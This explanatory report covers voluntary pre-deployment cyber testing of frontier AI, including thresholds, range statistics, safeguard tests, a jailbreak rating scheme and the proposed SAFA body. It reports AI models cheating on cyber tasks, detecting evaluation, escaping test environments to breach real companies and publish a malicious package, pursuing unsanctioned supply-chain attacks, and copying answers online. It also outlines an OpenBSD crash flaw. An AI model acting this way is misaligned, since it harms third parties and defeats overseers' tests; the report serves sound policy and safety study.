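# Voluntary pre-deployment testing of frontier AI for offensive cyber capability: what industry proposes and whether sign-up by developers can work

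## What is pre-deployment cyber testing, and who takes part in it?

Pre-deployment cyber testing measures how well an AI model can attack computer systems before its developer releases it. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a few companies build them, and the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These developers run many of the tests themselves and also let outsiders test some models early, including a government body in the United States and another in Britain. Nearly all of this testing depends on the developer's consent, so the company with the most to lose from a bad result usually decides whether outsiders can test its model.

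### What a model with offensive skill can do

Offensive cyber capability is a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, or to carry an attack through several stages. A vulnerability is a weakness of this kind, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

In one example from early 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had not yet announced, on OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for being unusually secure. They put OpenBSD's code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. It found one that was 27 years old. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer,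 it keeps a list of the stretches of data that the other computer has not yet acknowledged. It checked that the end of each acknowledged stretch was plausible, but never checked the start. An attacker could make the arithmetic overflow by supplying an absurd starting number. The machine would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly. The thousand runs that produced this bug and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000.

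OpenBSD's maintainers used that finding to write a patch, but an attacker could have used it to take down a company's network. People in the field call this "dual use", and it is hard to prevent. For now, a developer that wants a model good at fixing code should expect it to be good at attacking code too. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic never trained the model specifically for these skills, and that they came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop shared safety practices, describes methods for removing a dangerous skill from a model as still largely experimental.

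Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. But this is a forecast by employees of a company that sells the tool, and a single precedent is weak evidence. Their worry about the short term has better support. When they wrote, in April 2026, the model was finding potential vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers were fixing them, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1%. If a developer knows before release that its model can find vulnerabilities this quickly, it can at least give defenders a head start.

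### Capability, safeguards and staying in bounds

"Did the model pass its cyber test?" is a bad question, because testers may be trying to learn any of three quite different things.

Testers who want to know what a model can do run a capability evaluation with its safeguards weakened or switched off, since a user who gets around the safeguards can use the model's underlying abilities. Developers often supply the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with versions that have reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a 5 May 2026 statement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which they say they will add safeguards or hold back release. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' cyber thresholds cluster around two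 abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with a sophisticated attack, and carrying out a whole attack with no human involved.

In safeguard testing, the tester turns the model's protections back on and tries to get past them. These protections include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (automated filters that screen requests and answers), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes voluntary work of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI.

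Testing can also examine whether a model stays within its instructions, which matters even when nobody has bad intentions. A company may ask a model to attack one test server, and the model may attack a different one because that looks quicker. On 28 September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a supplier's software to reach its users) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A filter built to catch malicious users is unlikely to stop such attacks, because the user asked for nothing malicious.

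A good result on one of these does not make up for a missing result on another. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model the company had released (the one that most reliably behaves as intended), but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people give it harder tasks with less supervision.

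According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often run cyber evaluations on a model at three points: before applying any safety measures, after applying them, and as close to release as possible, because late training can change what the model can do.

### Before which deployment?

A model reaches people in steps, so a "pre-deployment" test may come before one step but well after another.

A developer's own staff get the model first, often with access to the company's code and servers. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model publicly. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review beforehand to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most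 concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. "Before deployment" usually means before customers get the model, so a model can pass a pre-deployment test after staff have already used it for weeks on the company's network.

Next, the developer may give access to **vetted partners**, which are organisations it has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It monitored them for misuse but did not block their requests, so that defenders could use the model's full ability. Testing the filters would therefore have shown little about safety at this stage, which depended on the choice of partners and the monitoring.

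**General access.** Once anyone with an account can use the model, preventing misuse depends much more on the filters. Anthropic said in the same system card that, for general releases of models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block plainly harmful uses, such as writing computer worms, and in many or most cases riskier dual-use work, such as developing exploits. The stages can also overlap. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, with less blocking than for ordinary customers. One model can now be in several deployments at once, each with different protections that need their own safeguard test.

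Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do not cover downloaded copies, further training can undo the model's built-in refusals, and the developer cannot recall the model once it is published. Preventing misuse therefore depends almost entirely on the capability evaluation, which the developer has to finish before publication.

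### The parties

Developers build the models, run the largest share of the tests and write up the results.

Contracted testers are outside specialists a developer hires to attack a model or measure what it can do. Other outside groups test by agreement with the developer, with or without pay. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, and tests models under agreements with developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It had no permanent legal basis at that date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

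The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after launch. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

*AI-Cyber Workstream*, from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), describes efforts to agree on threat models, evaluations and thresholds across member companies. Amazon and Meta are among the companies that have joined since the forum was founded.

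Security vendors sell protection against attacks. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were launch partners in Project Glasswing, which let them see what Mythos Preview could do to real systems before it became a concern for most of their customers.

| Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer; the public sees what it chooses to publish | The developer |
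| Contracted and other outside testers | The developer, if there is a paid contract; otherwise the tester's own funders | The tester and the developer, which may publish a summary | The developer |
| CAISI | The US government | The developer and officials from several agencies | The developer |
| UK AISI | The UK government | The developer and the UK government; sometimes the public | The developer |
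| Security vendors with early access | The vendor; for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gave usage credits | The vendor, which may share findings with the developer and other partners | The developer |

The last column matters most. Government testers can inform the deployment decision, but companies still make it. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute's work helps companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions". Britain might change this arrangement. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

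### Why 2026

Outside testers had been evaluating frontier models for a few years when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not make the model generally available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then published its own results, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* added that more models with these abilities would probably follow. One developer's caution can delay the spread of these abilities, but it cannot bind the next developer to reach the same level.

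The Trump administration had scrapped AI security reviews as too burdensome, but Cybersecurity Dive attributes its reversal to the Mythos announcement. Four weeks later, CAISI had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials were reportedly also considering an executive order that would make reviews mandatory. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that governments and industry need to work together on tests related to national security.

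During the summer, AI agents, which are models that take actions on their own, crossed boundaries in cybersecurity evaluations, and some breached real companies. Weeks later, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had still not released the text in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. UK AISI also had an incident during a routine cyber evaluation, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its testing. The argument for sharing had mostly been about comparing results, but these incidents also gave developers and testers a reason to share what they knew about keeping tests contained.

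### What a developer can sign up to

Companies and governments tend to use "testing commitments" to describe three separate undertakings, and a developer can accept any one of them without the others.

A developer can agree to test its models with the same method as other developers. This matters because results depend partly on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance with hacking tools, well-chosen prompts and a lot of computing power. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation is not standardised, which makes it difficult to compare developers' results. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to elicit its abilities. A developer that adopts a common method can still run its tests in private.

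The CAISI agreements give an outside tester access, which addresses the problem of testing being done in private. Access does not guarantee a good method. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, argued in May 2026 that CAISI would have to publish what it tests for, as well as name the companies it tests with. Access also does not oblige anyone to act afterwards. NIST says that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and it mentions no power to delay a release in its announcement.

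The third undertaking is to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back if testing shows that it crosses a stated threshold. Developers make these promises mainly in their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve such policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight set conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy rules out deploying a model at its "High" capability level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards even during development. METR's count is somewhat out of date, because Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy in February 2026. The count also covers all severe risks, not just cyber, and some of the twelve policies set no cyber threshold.

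Even a firm promise leaves the developer a lot of discretion, because the thresholds depend on words such as "significant" and "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that companies must use their own judgement about what those words mean. A shared method would reduce that discretion, and an outside tester could check how the company had used it.

Anthropic gave outsiders, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview and then kept the model from the general public. A footnote in Anthropic's system card states that the company's own safety policy did not require this restriction. The restriction was voluntary, so on the same facts another developer, or Anthropic itself under more competitive pressure, could have released the model to the public without breaking a promise.

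## How is a model tested for offensive cyber capability, and what does a result show?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the closest thing the industry has to a shared test method. It came out on 13 February after discussions among experts at the member companies. It describes what those companies do and leaves most choices to them, so a developer can follow it and still choose its own tasks, computing budget and interpretation of the scores. The method also predates Claude Mythos Preview, and in September it was still the newest technical report on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

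### The threat model

Before testing the model, the developer writes a threat model, an account of who might use the model to attack what, by which steps, and with how much damage. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and using past disasters as a guide. The developer then lays out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, and looks for the steps that stop most attackers today.

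Suppose a criminal gang can already write convincing phishing emails but cannot get from one infected laptop to a company's servers. A model that can move through a network would help this gang much more than one that writes better emails. The test should therefore measure movement through networks, and a high score on email-writing should cause little concern. A developer that doesn't work out what attackers are missing can end up with many scores and no idea which of them matter.

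The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an assessment as structured tests plus expert analysis of the results, both based on threat modelling. The 2026 report adds the details specific to cyber capability.

### Where developers draw the line

A threshold sets how much ability is too much. A developer could base it on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on the risk itself, which is the right quantity but very hard to estimate. Most developers use capability as a compromise, while Meta uses outcomes, meaning specific harmful events that the model could bring about. The forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

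| Developer | What crosses the line |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated zero-day attacks on well-secured popular software before defenders can patch; widespread economic damage through fraud at scale |
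| Microsoft | High: meaningful help for low-to-medium-skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks. Critical: meaningful help for low-skilled attackers in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new ways for experts to beat hardened targets |
| OpenAI | High: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: building zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out novel attacks from a high-level goal |

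The forum sees an emerging consensus on these thresholds, and they are broadly similar, but a tester applying them would notice differences. Amazon has in mind an attacker with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Meta's first threshold is defined by the target, a fully patched network with multi-factor login, and doesn't specify an attacker. The same model could therefore cross Amazon's threshold and stay below Meta's, with both companies reporting honestly.

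Most of the thresholds also concern unskilled attackers. The forum acknowledges that frameworks generally leave out expert, well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, although these may be able to do the most harm. It reasons that such groups gain less from the tools. That reasoning became harder to accept in April, when Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that human experts had missed for 27 years.

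The word "help" also needs a baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) left the choice of baseline open. If a developer compares each new model with the best model already on the market, every release may look like a small improvement and none may cross the threshold, even though two years of small improvements add up to a large one. If the baseline is a person using a search engine, every current frontier model might cross the threshold.

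### Choosing the tasks

The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a string of text, the "flag", inside a small simulated system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. This might require breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI has 95 narrow tasks of roughly this kind, in four tiers of difficulty. On its expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the difference between the top two is within the margin of error, and that every current frontier model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026. Testers can therefore no longer use the basic tasks to compare how dangerous these models are.

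Capture-the-flag scores have other problems. Testers tell the model exactly what to look for, which a real attacker often does not know, and its training data may include the solution to a public challenge.

Other tests use vulnerabilities from real software. The model gets a known flaw and has to write a working exploit. This is closer to what attackers do, because many attacks use flaws that the software's makers have announced but users have not yet patched. Anthropic cites CyberGym and OpenAI cites CVE-Bench, both of which draw on real vulnerabilities. Developers typically cite different benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public ones that its members cite, and seven of them appear in only one member's documents.

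A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps together. A model that is good at every separate step can still lose track of what it has learned, or keep trying an approach that doesn't work. Ranges reveal these failures, so they give better evidence about autonomous attacks than a collection of isolated tasks. But they usually have no defenders to notice the intrusion and remove the attacker.

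None of these tests involves a human user, although most thresholds are about how much a model helps people. A controlled trial would measure that help directly, by having some participants attempt an attack with the model's help and others with ordinary tools. The forum's list of more than 40 public evaluations, which it does not claim is complete, has only two that include such a trial, both from 2024. Trials are slow and need volunteers, but without one, a developer that reports "no significant uplift to novices" is usually inferring this from how well the model does alone.

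### Elicitation and the runs

Testers give the model hacking tools, suitable prompts and a limited number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models succeeded more often when given larger token budgets, according to AISI's *Blog*. Later work by the institute showed that the size of the budget also affects how fast frontier models appear to be improving. A score therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it, and a failure on a small budget shows only that the model could not complete the task within that budget. Criminals and governments may be willing to spend more than the tester did.

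Models can also score well by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes cheated in its cyber tasks by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An automatic grader that checks only for the flag would count a flag obtained by cheating as a success, so a person or another program has to read the transcripts.

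A test can also understate a model's capability, and this error is harder to catch. A model might perform below its ability because it has detected that it is being tested. In April 2026, an agent inside one of AISI's test environments identified the institute by name, despite the staff's initial countermeasures. The Frontier Model Forum lists models that conceal their abilities as an open problem for capability testing.

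### What ten attempts at a range can show

The AI Security Institute's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with a foothold in the network but no credentials, so it has to find weaknesses, steal logins and move from machine to machine.

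In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, up from 2 of 10 in the institute's first report on that model. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

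A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 30%, but its underlying chance of success could be quite different. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the exact 95% interval for that chance runs from just under 7% to just over 65%. There is about a 2.5% probability of three or more successes in ten attempts at the lower limit, and of three or fewer at the upper limit.

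If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, its chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10. This chance equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. So after ten straight failures, a tester using a one-sided 95% upper bound still cannot rule out that the model succeeds one time in four.

| Result | Completions | 95% bounds on the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones", April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
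| Newer Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones", May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, "The Last Ones", May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, "Cooling Tower", May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| A model that never finishes | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% (one-sided) |

The intervals are too wide to read much into the ranking. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview had 3 completions and the newer one had 6, but if the two were equally good, chance would split nine completions at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer one may well be better, but these twenty attempts don't establish it. Some older models had only five attempts at the full budget and completed none, so the upper bound on their completion rate is about 45%.

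If a voluntary scheme let a developer skip extra safeguards when its model finished this range in fewer than three of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would pass 38% of the time. A stricter scheme might fail any model that finished once, but a model with a true rate of 10% would still pass 35% of the time. If the developer could repeat the whole test three times and submit the lowest score, that model would pass 72% of the time. Whoever sets the pass mark therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

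More attempts would reduce the uncertainty. A tester needs 29 attempts with no completions to show with 95% confidence that the true completion rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. At 100 million tokens each, 59 attempts could use almost six billion tokens to test one model on one range. Developers spend far more on training, and the cost seems modest for a result that someone intends to rely on.

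If a model genuinely completes an attack on a range even once, that proves it can carry out the attack, and an attacker who can try many companies does not need a high success rate. A few failures are much weaker evidence that the model can't do it. A range is therefore better for detecting a dangerous capability than for showing that a model is safe.

The intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts. They leave out the difference between test ranges and real networks, which is probably the larger uncertainty. AISI's ranges are small networks with no active defence, and the attacker starts inside them. Meta's first threshold concerns a fully patched corporate network with multi-factor login, and OpenAI's High level mentions "reasonably hardened targets". Even if a model completed a range in ten out of ten attempts, it would be debatable whether it had reached either threshold.

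Newer range results are for models behind the frontier. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far in "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI lists no later range evaluation among its posts up to the end of October.

### From scores to a judgement

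No single test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers combine several. It identifies five tasks that would remove a bottleneck for attackers if a model could do them: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, developing complex malware, gaining wider privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help. For each task, the tester checks whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. The forum does not claim to know which combination of results is enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so two developers could get the same scores on the same tests and reach different conclusions.

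A safety case makes such a conclusion easier to check. AISI uses the term for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. In November 2024 it published a template for one part of such a case, the claim that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. To make this "inability" argument, a developer has to defend the claims that the threat model covers the attacks that matter, the tasks fairly represent those attacks, the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's ability, and the model still failed. The argument is only as strong as its weakest claim. Writing it down lets an outsider identify which claim looks weak, which is difficult when a developer publishes only a table of scores and the word "acceptable".

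The inability argument is becoming unavailable for the most capable models. Once a model has finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, its developer cannot claim that it is incapable of attacking a network. At most, the developer can argue that the model would fail against better-defended targets. Otherwise, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse. AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025.

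### Testing the safeguards

Developers layer their safeguards because each layer has known weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the whole field as nascent, and the forum's cyber report details the weaknesses. Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour without removing the underlying ability, so further training or a clever prompt can make it accessible again. Misuse is hard for classifiers to detect because security professionals and criminals often make the same requests. Monitoring accounts over time can catch patterns that a single request does not reveal, but human review is slow. Access limits depend on vetting, but people can fake credentials, and strict vetting can shut out small organisations that need the defensive help.

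A safeguard test needs a clear policy on what the safeguards should block. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, the restricted version of its Mythos model. Anthropic divides requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The model's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits. They should allow much low-risk dual-use work and all benign work, such as fixing known bugs. They also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic set a wide "safety margin". A tester therefore has to measure both how often the classifiers allow requests they should block and how often they block requests they should allow, since a filter that blocked everything would make no errors of the first kind but would be useless to defenders.

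The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of one safeguard from tests of the whole system. It recommends testing the system in the form that users will get, because parts that work separately can fail when combined. The Forum also values outside testers, who have seen other companies' defences and do not share the developer's blind spots.

Results so far vary widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, measured the cost of developing an attack on the safeguards of four models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to extract harmful information in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyber alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one technique that works across many harmful requests) and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. These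 two results are encouraging, although $14,000 is not much money for a criminal group. Safeguard results also go out of date as new attacks are developed. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Rating a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Testers nearly always find some, so a developer has to decide which ones justify delaying a release. The US government faced a practical version of this problem in June 2026, when officials heard, within days of Fable 5's release, that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, and the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access,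 as CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts. The company and the officials had no agreed scale for how serious the jailbreak was.

Anthropic proposed a scheme for rating jailbreaks after it restored access, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar one, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The forum will take comments on this draft until 21 December, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

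An assessor scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four scales. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what 0 and 3 mean on each.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
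| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort, and the attack runs automatically |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The assessor adds severity and likelihood together to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating.

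Suppose a researcher finds a long series of messages that makes a model hunt for vulnerabilities in one brand of router. The model does this as effectively as it would without safeguards, so the capability gain is 3. The trick works on nothing else, so the scope is 0. An expert has to guide the model throughout, so ease of deployment is 0. The researcher has posted the messages on a public forum, so ease of discovery is 3. The total is 6 out of 12.

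Another jailbreak might work on every kind of attack and be easy enough for a novice to run, but be very expensive to discover and produce nothing beyond what free tools already offer. It would score 0, 3, 3 and 0, which also adds up to 6. A plain sum would therefore rate the two jailbreaks equally, even though only the first gives attackers something new. The ceiling limits the second jailbreak's rating, and the floor stops the first jailbreak's narrowness and awkwardness from lowering its rating too far.

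The most debatable feature of the scheme is that its baseline moves. If a freely available model could find the same router flaws next year, the capability gain of the first jailbreak would drop to 0, although the jailbreak had not changed. This is reasonable for deciding what to fix today, since blocking a jailbreak does little good when attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. But it also means that one careless developer can lower everyone else's ratings, because a model that anyone can break for $24 becomes part of what attackers already have. Over several years, the ratings could stay flat or fall while the damage an attacker can do keeps growing.

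Anthropic's earlier draft differs in letting assessors raise a rating above the calculated level but never lower it. They can raise it, for instance, when a jailbreak has already produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software. This one-way rule is useful because, under a voluntary scheme, the developer may well be rating jailbreaks of its own product.

### The release decision

At the end of testing, the developer has capability results, safeguard results and perhaps a list of rated jailbreaks. It can release the model to everyone, release it in stages, or keep it back. No formula connects the results to the choice. The Frontier Model Forum does not prescribe a combination of safeguards, and it concedes that deciding how much risk is acceptable takes input from policymakers and security experts as well as developers. A model clearly should not go on general release if it crosses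 a threshold and its safeguards are easy to defeat. Most real cases will be less clear, with a capability that might be over the threshold and safeguards that have held so far.

### When a test reaches real systems

In a realistic test of hacking ability, testers give a capable model hacking tools and tell it to attack a target. In 2026, several models tested this way attacked the wrong target.

According to the Greek technology site Infocom, OpenAI acknowledged in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had left a restricted test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to turn 898 real vulnerabilities into working attacks.

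Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies. A testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. In August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had breached a third party's systems after a similar error.

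Problems also arose in government testing. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

That month a group of scientists published a non-binding open letter with 499 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers whose work modern AI builds on. According to Infocom, the signatories want organisations that develop, run or test models with offensive cyber skills to disconnect those models from the internet by default, at least at first. If a model stays connected, they want its permissions to reflect how hard its behaviour is to predict. They also want an international body to set standards for containment, record failures and later make them public.

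A disconnected test may miss attacks that make sense only on a live network, but disconnection also helps stop the model from looking up answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment and copied answers from GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Without a check for this, its score would have measured its ability to look things up.

These incidents matter for proposals that several developers share a tester. A shared tester that made a mistake in its test environment would expose outsiders to the models of every developer it serves, rather than just one developer's, and it would hold the industry's strongest models with their safeguards off. Before the first run, its contracts would need to settle who checks that the environment is sealed, who has to tell a victim, and how long the tester keeps its logs. Anthropic could find its three cases only because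 it still had the records of those 141,000 runs.

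## How do the leading developers propose to share the testing?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a joint body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write common rules for testing models before release. In early December 2026 it was still a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in October, but no company statement or major news organisation's report seems to support this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article published on 2 December, reviews what followed the industry's calls for oversight in September. It mentions a voluntary accord at the White House but no new standards body.

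Developers have also tried testing one another's models, and some have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. So far, all of these arrangements leave the release decision with the developer.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea behind SAFA comes from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who published his plan on 14 July 2026 while he was the company's chief executive. He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

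In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would get most of its money from industry and answer to the federal government. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share such a model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test the model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its guardrails. If a serious vulnerability turned up after release, the developer and the body would work on it together.

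Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests met that standard, so the voluntary stage has no fixed end.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model the day before release and still be taking part. Even a full 30-day review might start late. For Claude Mythos Preview, it would have begun when Anthropic's staff had been using the model for 12 days.

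Hassabis wants the body to consult developers on the tests at first and later to write "held-out" tests, which it would keep secret from them because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to do well or to look harmless on them. He also suggests updating the tests about every quarter and dropping those that have become too easy. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

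In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted a majority-independent board and hoped to see the body running "before year-end". He called the government's treatment of Anthropic in June a wake-up call. An export-control order had led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure. To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. A developer in that position could reasonably prefer a standing body with known tests, even demanding ones, to an official who might act without warning.

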